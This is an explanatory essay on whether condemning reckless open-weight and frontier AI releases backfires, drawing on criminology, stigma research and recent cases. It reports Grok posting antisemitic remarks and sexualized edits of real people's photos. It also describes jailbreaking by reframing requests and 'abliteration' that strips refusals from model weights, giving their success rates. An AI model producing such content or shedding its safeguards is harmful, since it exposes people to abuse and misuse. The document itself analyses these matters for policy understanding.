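# Does condemning reckless AI releases raise the standing of those who make them?

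## Release norms, the people who break them, and what a backfire would be

A release norm is a shared expectation about how an AI developer should make a new model available, such as by testing it for dangerous abilities first. Researchers, companies and officials sometimes condemn a release as reckless because they think it broke such a norm. The people they condemn do not always mind, and in some online communities a denunciation from a large AI company or a member of Congress may raise their standing. If it does, condemning one release could encourage others like it. How likely that is depends partly on how models circulate and who alters them.

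### Open weights and refusals

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through a website or an app. ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and people in the field call such models closed. The developer can instead publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight. The press often calls them "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that name for models released with their training data and code as well.

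There are many ordinary reasons to want open weights. Businesses can retrain an open-weight model cheaply and keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study its internal workings. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Developers train most models, open and closed, to refuse some requests. A mainstream chatbot will usually decline to explain how to make explosives from household items. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by Huo Jingnan of NPR, notes that some harmful requests still get through and that users complain about models refusing innocuous ones. People use a closed model through the company that runs it, so the company can add other safeguards. Anthropic, for example, screens queries for signs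 of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can shut down an account. No company monitors how a downloaded model is used, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

### What a careful release looks like

Testing before release is the most basic norm. The usual tests fall short for an open model, since the model people use may differ from the one the developer tested. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore ask developers to retrain their own model for harmful ends before release, measure what it can then do, and judge the release by that worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests that include deliberate retraining for harm.

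Developers should also build in safeguards that still work after people download the model. Refusal training works poorly for this purpose. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better because users cannot recover what the model never learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes such filtering as ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

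Staged release means letting progressively larger groups use a model, so that flaws come to light while the developer can still stop. The Chinese company Z.ai did a version of this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, Z.ai published the weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model. Tse and colleagues hold this up as an example of good practice, which one should read knowing that three of their framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. Anthropic was less impressed. In late September it published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. So a developer can follow a norm and still draw condemnation, since people disagree about how much caution is enough. (Anthropic, for its part, sells closed models that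 compete with Z.ai's.)

The last of the main norms is to publish a safety report. This is already law in California, where SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before deploying a new one, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

US law requires little of AI developers beyond disclosure. California has no standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), although the state has announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety practices at the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). All six are American, so the accord leaves out the Chinese companies that make many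 of the leading open models. CGTN (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

These rules do little to constrain hobbyists who remove the refusals from someone else's model and post the result. If they face any penalty for breaking a norm, it is mainly other people's reactions.

### Why nobody can recall a download

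A closed developer can switch off a model after releasing it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai, an open developer, cannot switch off the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers.

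Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and GitHub, where programmers share code, can partly remedy a release by deleting the copies they host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

Condemnation cannot bring back a model's weights once they are out. If it does any good, it does so mainly by influencing what the same developer does with its next model, whether a platform goes on hosting the current one, and what bystanders do. Bystanders here are people who might release, host or fund a model and have not yet taken a side.

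### Three communities, and a fourth that shares only a name

Jailbreakers get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They do this without altering the model, by changing how the request is worded, for instance by framing it as a role-play or a poem. The target is often a closed model, so the company can patch a weakness once it learns of it, and the jailbreaker then looks for another. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that, as of late 2025, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

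An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose weights someone has changed so that it seldom or never refuses. The change is permanent, and every copy of the model keeps it. One popular family of methods is called abliteration. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, while modified ones complied with 80.0%. Some people want these models for purposes other than harm, including security researchers and perhaps police who want to simulate a possible attack.

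Effective accelerationists ("e/acc"), by contrast, share opinions more than a craft. They want faster and less restricted technology. The movement grew up on Twitter around an account called Beff Jezos, whose owner turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the figures it attracted, and describes AI safety as one of the movement's chief adversaries. Some supporters put "e/acc" in their display names to show solidarity. They may matter less for releasing models themselves than for applauding, and sometimes funding, the people who do.

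It is unclear how much of that audience remains. A 2026 opinion post, *the slow death of the accelerationist*, suggests that rebellion was the movement's central tenet and declares the movement mostly dead. A reader replies that it would naturally fade once it had won. Neither gives figures, but evidence about e/acc from 2024, when the movement was loudest, may be a poor guide to the present.

The three communities overlap, since the same person can jailbreak a closed model, publish an uncensored one and identify as e/acc. But many people do only one of these, so a remark about one group should not be treated as a finding about the others.

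None of them has anything to do with the violent extremists who are also called accelerationists. In that older usage, the word refers to people who want to hasten the collapse of society, often by terrorism. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes one such community, the Active Club Network, as neofascist and as preparing for war against an imagined "White genocide". GNET was still publishing on neo-Nazi accelerationists in November 2026. Research on how such groups respond to bans and public disgrace can be useful for thinking about AI, but the analogy covers only how people react to pressure, not what they want.

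### Criticism, stigma, exclusion and legal penalty

"Condemnation" covers several things that work in different ways, and studies of it often measure them together.

Criticising a release means arguing that it was wrong or too risky. Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 is criticism because it makes a claim about cyberattacks that Z.ai or anyone else can dispute.

Stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers a person's standing with an audience. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models, and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". WYSU observed that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people download these models and the tools to make them, are not black markets. Ogles also argued that the models are dangerous, which is criticism. The phrase "black market" adds no evidence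 of danger but likens the people who share the models to smugglers. Whether it disgraces them depends on the audience, since a label that lowers someone's standing in Washington might have no effect on a forum of hobbyists.

Exclusion, or deplatforming, means removing a person, a group or their work from an online service. Hugging Face can do this to a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes, which makes the model harder to find whether or not anyone feels ashamed. Legal penalties differ from exclusion because the state enforces them. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can impose civil penalties on companies that do not comply, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

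If an online group shrinks after newspapers denounce it, its host bans it and police arrest two of its leaders, we can't confidently attribute the decline to the newspaper coverage. Nor can we confidently blame the coverage if the group grows, because the ban or the arrests may have angered people who were unmoved by the coverage.

### Four questions that make up "backfire"

Condemnation backfires when it leads to more of the condemned conduct, or more harm from it, than silence would have. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened under silence. WYSU reported in 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, against about 600 in 2024. The rise may not reflect defiance, because over the same period new tools turned abliteration from a job for a senior specialist into one that can take a few minutes on a cheap laptop. The number might well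 have soared without any condemnation.

It helps to break the idea of a backfire into four questions:

1. Do people want the forbidden thing more?
2. Does the condemned person gain standing?
3. Do more releases follow?
4. Does more harm follow?

Condemning a model can increase demand for it without improving its maker's reputation. If an official denounces an uncensored model by name, curious people may go looking for it, perhaps because of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. They may want the file without knowing or caring who made it.

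Condemnation may make the maker a minor celebrity without leading to more reckless releases. Admirers may follow the account but never publish a model themselves, and the maker may not want to attract officials' attention again. Even if a few admirers imitate the maker, the condemnation may have deterred more bystanders, such as a company that was about to release something untested. Whether condemnation backfires depends on its total effect on all these people, and those it deterred are much harder to see than the imitators.

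More releases need not bring more harm either. Specialists talk about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues judge this risk to be minimal when a new open model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The audience for a typical new release may also be tiny. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, and downloads may overcount users, since one person can download the same file several times. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions to risk can compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own.

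Harm can also rise while the number of releases stays flat. A would-be fraudster can learn what to search for from a denunciation that names a model. Someone may lose their savings as a result, but a count of new releases would show no backfire.

People who fear a backfire argue that condemnation gives those who break release norms a standing they could not easily have earned otherwise, and that this standing draws others to copy them. Those who favour speaking out reply that condemnation still restrains releases, because companies, hosts and funders have reputations to protect, even if some people celebrate defiance. A third view is that both sides overrate the effect of condemnation, since people make and share these models because they find them useful or as a matter of principle, and condemnation does not change those reasons.

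## The case that condemnation raises the standing of those condemned

Sociologists who studied delinquent boys, dance musicians and clubbers developed the idea that condemnation can raise a person's standing. Members of a group feel judged by a mainstream they do not respect. They invert its values, treating what it considers faults as merits. When someone from the mainstream condemns a member, the others take this as proof that the member has really broken with outsiders, and give that member more standing.

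The argument depends most on its third step. Anyone on a forum can claim to despise AI companies' safety rules without risking anything. A denunciation from one of those companies is harder to get, and its target may lose a job offer or an account on a hosting site as a result. Admirers can therefore treat the denunciation as better evidence of commitment than anything the target could post.

### Groups that prize disapproval

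In *Delinquent Boys* (1955), the American sociologist Albert Cohen tried to explain why gangs of working-class boys stole things they had no use for and often threw them away. He argued that schools judged every boy by middle-class standards, such as ambition and good manners, which working-class families had not prepared their sons to meet. A boy who kept failing could go on trying, or he could join other boys in the same position and settle on standards by which they would all do better. The gang inverted the middle-class standards, so an act could earn respect because teachers disapproved of it. Cohen suspected that the boys scorned middle-class approval so loudly because they still cared about it.

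Some users of uncensored models have roughly this grievance. If a chatbot refuses an innocent question about a medicine, the user may feel that a company has taken them for a criminal. Cohen would expect people with many such experiences to admire whomever the company condemns. His account fits effective accelerationism less well. Andreessen and Tan have succeeded by nearly every conventional measure, and if they feel looked down on, it is probably by journalists and academics.

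Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) suggests another way for condemnation to backfire, one that doesn't depend on pride. Becker argued that groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, so no act is deviant in itself. Once people are publicly labelled deviant, employers and respectable friends avoid them. They drift towards others with the same label, who teach them how to justify what they do and how to do it better. A developer banned from a platform might similarly end up on a forum where makers of uncensored models swap techniques.

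Becker also noticed that people who are condemned judge their condemners in turn. He had played piano in Chicago dance bands, and the musicians he studied looked down on everyone else as "squares" and told admiring stories about colleagues who flouted the squares' conventions.

Cohen and Becker explain how a group can come to discount outsiders' opinions. A group may even come to want outsiders to think badly of it, as Sarah Thornton argued in *Club Cultures* (1995), her book on British dance culture. She used the term "subcultural capital" for standing among clubbers. They earned it by "being in the know" (quoted from the book on the website Jahsonic) and by owning the right limited-edition records, though someone outside the scene might see no value in either.

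According to Pen and Sword's description of the book, flyers and listings brought clubbers together, the music press turned them into self-conscious subcultures, and tabloid front pages sometimes recast them as "movements". Thornton argued that hostile tabloid stories about acid house in the late 1980s helped the scene by confirming for clubbers that their music was subversive. Friendly coverage in the same papers did more damage, because clubbers didn't want to like what the tabloids recommended. By the same logic, a jailbreaker would be flattered to be denounced in Congress and embarrassed to be praised by an AI company.

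However, ReviseSociology's *Sarah Thornton* (2023), a teaching summary, stresses Thornton's finding that club cultures did not oppose the mainstream and that clubbers had little in common away from the dance floor. They may have enjoyed looking dangerous without wanting to defy anybody. Much of the applause for a condemned model could come from the same enjoyment.

### Sherman's conditions for defiance

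The criminologist Lawrence Sherman was interested in what people do after a punishment, more than in who admires them for it. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, started from the awkward fact that punishment sometimes reduces later crime, sometimes increases it and sometimes does neither. He used "defiance" for a net rise in the number of people offending, in how often they offend or in how serious their offences are, when the cause is a "proud, shameless reaction" to the punishment. He thought that four conditions were necessary:

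1. The offender sees the sanction as unfair.
2. The offender is poorly bonded to, or alienated from, the person imposing the sanction or the community which that person represents.
3. The offender sees the sanction as stigmatizing, meaning that it rejects the person and not just the lawbreaking act.
4. The offender refuses to acknowledge the shame that the sanction has actually caused.

All four conditions must hold at once. Sherman expected even an unfair punishment to deter people who have strong bonds and accept the shame. He expected it to make no difference to people who have strong bonds but deny the shame, and either to make no difference to people who have weak bonds but accept the shame or possibly to deter them.

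The theory is about criminal punishment, but it carries over fairly easily to public condemnation. Ogles's "black market" remark comes closer to the third condition than Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 does, because the remark was about people and the report was about a release. Hobbyists who feel no tie to Congress already meet the second condition. Sherman would expect more defiance after the remark than after the report, and hardly any from a start-up founder who depends on American investors and customers.

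He also accepted that a sanction can lead the wider community to comply even when the person sanctioned does not, so one maker's defiance does not show that condemnation has backfired overall.

The theory has had a mixed record in tests. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, used police records and interviews for 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945, all of whom had come into contact with the police at least once. The interviewers had asked how the police treated them the first time. Bouffard and Piquero sorted the men by their answers and counted how many had further contacts:

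| How the men saw their first contact | Number of men | Had further contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | 52% |
| Unfair, strong bonds | 57 | 61% |
| Unfair or stigmatizing, weak bonds, accepted the shame | 34 | 79% |
| Unfair or stigmatizing, weak bonds, denied the shame | 12 | 67% |

Sherman's theory predicts that the 12 men who denied the shame would be the most likely to offend again, but those who accepted it reoffended more often. After adjustments for race, IQ and earlier misbehaviour, the men who accepted the shame had nearly three times the odds of continuing to offend as the men who were treated fairly, while the men who denied it had no higher odds. Twelve men are too few to settle the matter, and the measures were rough. Finishing high school, for example, stood in for strong social bonds. Still, a sense of unfairness combined with weak bonds seems to have mattered more than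 a proud refusal of shame. This is a problem for the argument that condemnation raises standing, because that argument depends on pride.

A Dutch test gave Sherman's theory less support. In *Weerspannigheid en delinquentie* (2004), van der Laan reports interviews with 145 young people from secondary schools and a juvenile prison, followed by 117 more interviews about nine months later. Those who felt that the police had treated them badly later committed more offences. But the link faded once van der Laan accounted for how much they were offending at the start, and neither of two versions of the theory fitted the data. Two rounds of interviews may have been too few to catch defiance as it developed.

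Criminologists still disagree about how common defiance is. Braithwaite (2018) thinks its effects exceed those of deterrence in most circumstances, though he adds that punishment that fails to deter one offender may slightly deter others. Sherman (2014), in *Experiments in criminal sanctions*, is more guarded. He writes that the best answer to what punishment does to the punished is "it depends", and that how its effects vary remains largely unpredictable.

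### Three ways to answer a stigma

People can respond to disgrace in ways other than defiance. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) distinguishes three responses and illustrates each with a country.

The first is stigma recognition, which means accepting the judgement and trying to meet the standard behind it. West German leaders did this after the Second World War. They sought acceptance from their former enemies, joined the new European institutions and, especially from the 1980s, treated remembering Nazi crimes as a public duty. By 2007 Germany's standing had recovered so far that when Poland's prime minister brought up the war dead in an argument over EU voting rights, other governments treated Poland as the country that had misbehaved.

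Stigma rejection means accepting the standard but denying that one has fallen short of it. In 2000 the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government, and the other 14 EU members froze bilateral relations. Austrian leaders insisted that Austria shared Europe's values and that the accusation of xenophobia was baseless, and after seven months the 14 governments backed down. Adler-Nissen suggests that the affair may have strengthened the far right, and notes that two far-right parties held about a third of the seats in parliament after the 2008 election. However, the Freedom Party's share of the vote had fallen from about 27% to 10% in 2002, at the first election after the sanctions, which weakens the case that they backfired.

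Counter-stigmatization means treating the stigma as a source of pride and blaming the accusers in return. Cuba is Adler-Nissen's example. The United States has kept up a trade embargo on the country since the 1960s, and in 1996 it passed a law to penalise foreign companies that traded there. Cuban leaders presented their defiance as an honour and the embargo as the real crime. This worked diplomatically. Canada, Mexico and the EU made it illegal for their citizens to comply with the embargo, and in 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned it by 187 votes to 3.

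A developer who recognises the stigma might withdraw a model, or test the next one more carefully. A developer who rejects the stigma will argue that the release was safe. Z.ai, for instance, could point to its security partners' evaluation of GLM-5.3. People who fear that condemnation will backfire are thinking of counter-stigmatization, in which a developer might quote the denunciation in an online profile and call the accuser a censor. Rejection is easily mistaken for counter-stigmatization, but a developer who protests that the model was properly tested is upholding the norm that developers should test, even if the protest is rude.

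Adler-Nissen chose the three countries because each roughly fits one of the responses, so they don't show how common the responses are. She also says that a state needs some economic strength or some allies to succeed with the third response, and Cuba had Soviet subsidies and later Venezuelan oil. Even with this support, pride did not make up for lost trade. The embargo stayed, and the Cuban economy shrank considerably when Soviet aid stopped.

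### The award that came back

A small company can sometimes do what Cuba did, and much faster. *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes the case of Lora DiCarlo, a women-led start-up that made sex technology. In 2019 the company won an innovation award from the Consumer Electronics Show, the world's largest technology fair, but the organisers then withdrew it, calling the product "immoral, obscene, and profane". The company publicised the decision, and people online accused the organisers of sexism and double standards. The organisers gave the award back and changed their rules for the whole category of products.

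Neva Bojovic, Raghu Garud and Jacob Klopp break the reversal into three stages in *Turning the Tables on the Stigmatizers in the Digital Age*, a summary for the journal's website. The company collected evidence of unfair treatment, such as emails. It then used press releases and social media to find supporters. The supporters directed their anger at the organisers, who had to give way. The summary advises others in the company's position to appeal to widely shared values, because the blame is most likely to rebound when the public sees an injustice.

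A condemned AI developer could follow the same course if the accuser had been unfair or hypocritical. If a company denounces an open-weight model for a weakness that its own closed model shares, the open-weight developer can publish the comparison, and people with no interest in open weights may take the developer's side. This would be much harder if the complaint were sound and the accuser did not share the fault. However, the study covers one successful case, and firms that tried this and failed would have attracted less notice.

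### When open norm-breaking looks authentic

Some of the best experimental evidence that condemnation can raise standing comes from politics. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) asked how voters could find a politician authentic while knowing that he lied. They proposed that a politician who openly breaks the establishment's norms makes himself unacceptable to it, and that voters who think the establishment is illegitimate take this as a sign that he is on their side. This is very close to the idea that condemnation by outsiders confirms that someone has broken with them.

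They tested it in two online experiments, with 424 and 400 participants, about an imaginary college student government election in which the main issue was a campus ban on alcohol. Participants first took a sham personality test, which assigned them at random to the same "type" as one of the two candidates. In one version, the candidate who opposed the ban correctly pointed out that the research behind it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In the other, he made the same claim when participants knew it to be false, and added that the researchers had a "radical feminist agenda".

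Hahl and colleagues also varied whether participants had a reason to distrust the people in charge. In the first experiment, some participants read that the rival candidate, an insider, had profited from his connections and ignored a student who needed help. In the second, some read that the college administration was siding with newcomers against the college's traditions. Participants then rated the anti-ban candidate's authenticity from 1 to 7. Those of his own "type" gave these average ratings:

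| | Truthful candidate | Lying candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with a grievance | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Experiment 1, no grievance | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Experiment 2, with a grievance | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Experiment 2, no grievance | 4.72 | 3.68 |

Lying made the candidate seem more authentic only to people with a grievance, by almost two points in the first experiment and half a point in the second. Without the grievance, lying lowered his authenticity rating by about a point, even among people on his own side. The pattern was the same for men and women, and for Trump and Clinton voters. In the first experiment, aggrieved participants on his own side still rated the liar as less considerate than the truthful candidate.

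If these results carry over to AI, a maker who boasts of skipping safety tests should impress people who believe that AI companies talk about safety to protect their sales. The boast should lose the maker respect among people who trust the companies' motives, including those who like open models. The effect of a denunciation would therefore depend heavily on how many members of a community already hold a grievance, and jailbreakers and makers of uncensored models may not all hold one.

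In these experiments, nobody in the story denounced the candidate. Participants saw him break the norms and drew their own conclusions. The results therefore support the idea that open norm-breaking can look authentic, but they don't show whether a denunciation adds anything to what the audience has already seen.

### Standing inside a group and influence outside it

Even if condemnation makes someone a hero on a forum with a few thousand members, little may change outside it. In the experiments, participants who did not share the lying candidate's "type" never found him more authentic than the truthful one, whether or not there was a grievance.

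The case of Lora DiCarlo supports the same conclusion. Rather than inverting mainstream values, the company accused the organisers of breaking values that most of the public shared, and so won over people who had no stake in its product. A maker who is proud of having no safety rules can hardly do this. The boast that earns it standing inside the group may also put off potential allies outside it.

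How much this matters depends on what the person wants to release. Training a large model from scratch takes investors, staff and many chips. Admiration on a forum does not pay for these, though it may help a little. Thornton observed that DJs and music journalists made a living from their subcultural capital, and a condemned maker might likewise turn notoriety into donations or a job. But a company that needs hundreds of millions of dollars has to impress people who are unlikely to see condemnation as an honour.

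By contrast, someone can post an abliterated model without an investor, and a fraudster who downloads it doesn't have to admire whoever made it. The esteem of a small group might therefore be enough to motivate a release that affects people far outside that group.

The denunciation would probably have to single someone out, however. Hugging Face already has thousands of abliterated models, so posting another one doesn't make anyone look like a rebel. A politician who names one maker sets that maker apart from the rest and gives them more to boast about than a general attack on uncensored models would.

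Neither the experiments nor the tests of Sherman's theory measured whether admirers then copy the person they admire. A few providers account for most downloads, so a denunciation that inspired 50 beginners might do less harm than one that persuaded a single popular maker to carry on.

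## The case that condemnation restrains releases even when some people celebrate defiance

People who defend public condemnation can accept nearly everything in the case above, including that a forum may celebrate a maker whom Congress has denounced. But they would add that the critics were mainly addressing other people, such as a founder with an untested model, an engineer who could refuse to work on it, or a platform that might host it. These people need employers, investors, hosts and collaborators, and most of them will never post about the release, so praise from a few defiant people online is a poor guide to whether the condemnation worked.

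Émile Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that punishment does little to reform criminals and mainly affects honest people, whose shared beliefs would weaken if an offence met no response. Several hundred AI researchers reasoned similarly in 2022 when they condemned the release of GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from an abusive forum, and complained that their field had no settled norms for such releases.

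### What bystanders learn from a condemnation

A founder who is thinking of releasing a model without testing it for dangerous abilities may have little idea whether an investor would mind. If researchers she hopes to hire post that a similar release was reckless, she learns who objects and that they will say so under their own names. She also learns that her investors have probably read the same posts.

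This is why it matters that the condemnation is public. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe described how public events create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A private email could make the same criticism, but the founder wouldn't learn from it what her investors expect of one another. An investor who would personally tolerate the release may still pull out if he thinks the other investors will.

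Condemnation can restrain a release without changing anyone's mind about it. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) showed a similar effect in the opposite direction in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they invited people in strongly Republican states to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. When participants believed their answer was anonymous, 54% agreed, compared with 34% when they thought a researcher might contact them about it. The gap disappeared among participants first told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The news seems to have changed how people expected to be judged more than it changed their views on immigration. Condemnation should have the reverse effect, making people warier of doing in public what they would do in private.

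The experiment also suggests that condemnation will fail to restrain people who post abliterated models under pseudonyms. Unlike a company with a name, an office and a payroll, they are in much the same position as the participants who answered anonymously.

Bystanders must also believe that somebody will take the trouble to punish. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Robert Axelrod (1986) simulated this problem with players who could cheat and could punish cheaters at some loss to themselves. Successful strategies spread. The norm against cheating tended to collapse because players did better by leaving the punishing to others. When players could also punish those who let cheating pass, the norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs. Galán and Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005, ran it for far longer, and found this result much less reliable. A hosting platform faces a similar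 choice. It gains little by dropping a popular model, but it may do so anyway if its customers will blame it for keeping the model.

However, condemning a behavior can encourage bystanders to copy it by making it seem common. Robert Cialdini and colleagues put signs at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were carrying off fossil wood, and described the results in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (2006). When the researchers lamented on the signs that many past visitors had taken wood, people stole about 8% of the marked pieces. When they simply asked visitors not to take any, people stole under 2%. An official who complains that thousands of uncensored models are easy to download may likewise convince a hesitant developer that everybody is releasing them.

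### Z.ai and the two-week wait

Z.ai looks at first like a good example of a developer responding to disapproval. It released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with open weights on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that within days security researchers were worrying that the model made advanced hacking much cheaper. On 8 July CAISI, a US government testing centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the model's safeguards and security as "mixed".

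On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. The company wrote that the model's abilities would help defenders but also "create clear dual-use risks" (quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). On the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, it added that skill at hacking had "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai told Reuters' Baptista and Chen that it would use the delay to strengthen the safeguards and would restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

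Z.ai then released the whole model. The Italian technology firm noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline. Anyone could download, modify and resell them. Under one unusual condition of the licence, companies that sell access to models and have revenues above $10 billion a year must first pass a security review by Z.ai. This could restrain a large cloud company but would hardly restrain a criminal. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, as already out while those of the larger model were still due.

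Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic report that criticised the release.

The best-known warnings came too late to have caused Z.ai's delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published his on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced the delay, and Anthropic's report followed at the end of September. The complaints about GLM-5.2 came earlier, but they were fairly mild and were about a weaker model.

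There are other good explanations for the delay. GLM-5.3 was more dangerous than its predecessor. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it completed 105 tasks within the shorter of two time limits, against 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai may also have been anticipating US regulation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. The delay was also good advertising. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models to vetted organisations because of their hacking skills, and by adopting a similar scheme Z.ai could suggest that its own model belonged in the same class.

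Z.ai also lost little by waiting. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an earlier review from 18 August, notes that people could already use the model through an API, by sending requests to a hosted copy.

Still, the episode gives the bystander argument some support. Z.ai was winning customers among Western developers, so it had a reputation to protect outside China, and it chose to explain itself by appealing to the norm when it could have mocked people's worries. A company that says its model needs testing before release also makes it harder for the next company to say that testing is pointless. But the evidence shows only that a release norm can affect how a company times and justifies a release, not that fear of condemnation will stop one.

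### xAI and the missing safety report

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a better test because the criticism was blunt and came before the change. On 8 July 2025, the version of xAI's Grok model then running on the social network X posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The next day, xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety report.

TechCrunch reported the following week that researchers at rival labs had objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, acknowledged that he worked for a competitor but called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults too, but said that they at least tested their models and wrote down what they found.

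Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Adler-Nissen would call this stigma rejection. Hendrycks did not dispute that developers should test, so the argument turned to why nobody outside the company could see the results.

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4, a short document setting out test results and safeguards. It covered knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking, and described filters meant to block the most dangerous requests. xAI published model cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November when it released the models, as the critics had asked.

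Criticism was not the only pressure on xAI to publish the Grok 4 card. At the end of July, xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers of the most powerful models to document their risk assessments. The corresponding duties under the AI Act took effect on 2 August, although the EU would not enforce them for another year. xAI had also promised to finish a risk management policy by May, but published it late, on the same day as the Grok 4 card. The criticism may only have sped up a document that xAI would have published anyway. Still, no regulator had threatened xAI over the Grok 4 card in particular, which makes this the clearer of the two xAI episodes in which criticism may have worked.

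The controversy did not seem to deter at least one important customer. On 14 July, while it continued, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Grok's sexualized images

The second dispute arose after users of X found in late December 2025 they could ask Grok to edit pictures of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly.

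Condemnation alone achieved little. xAI had kept the "spicy" setting on its image generator after consumer groups complained about it the previous August. Victims, campaigners and journalists later protested too. Musk responded to some of the pictures with laughing emojis. On 3 January he blamed the users, warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and the tool stayed on.

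By then governments had begun to act. On 2 January India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted the company on 5 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered it to preserve documents. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and on 14 January California's attorney general opened another. Late that day X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. But Reuters reporters were still obtaining sexualized images from Grok in February.

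Each change to the product thus came after a threat that could cost the company money or access to a country, and the larger change came after the more serious threats. The protests were still useful, because regulators read newspapers and would probably have moved more slowly, or not at all, without the outcry. In that sense regulators are also bystanders, with unusual power. But the episode provides little evidence that disgrace alone was enough.

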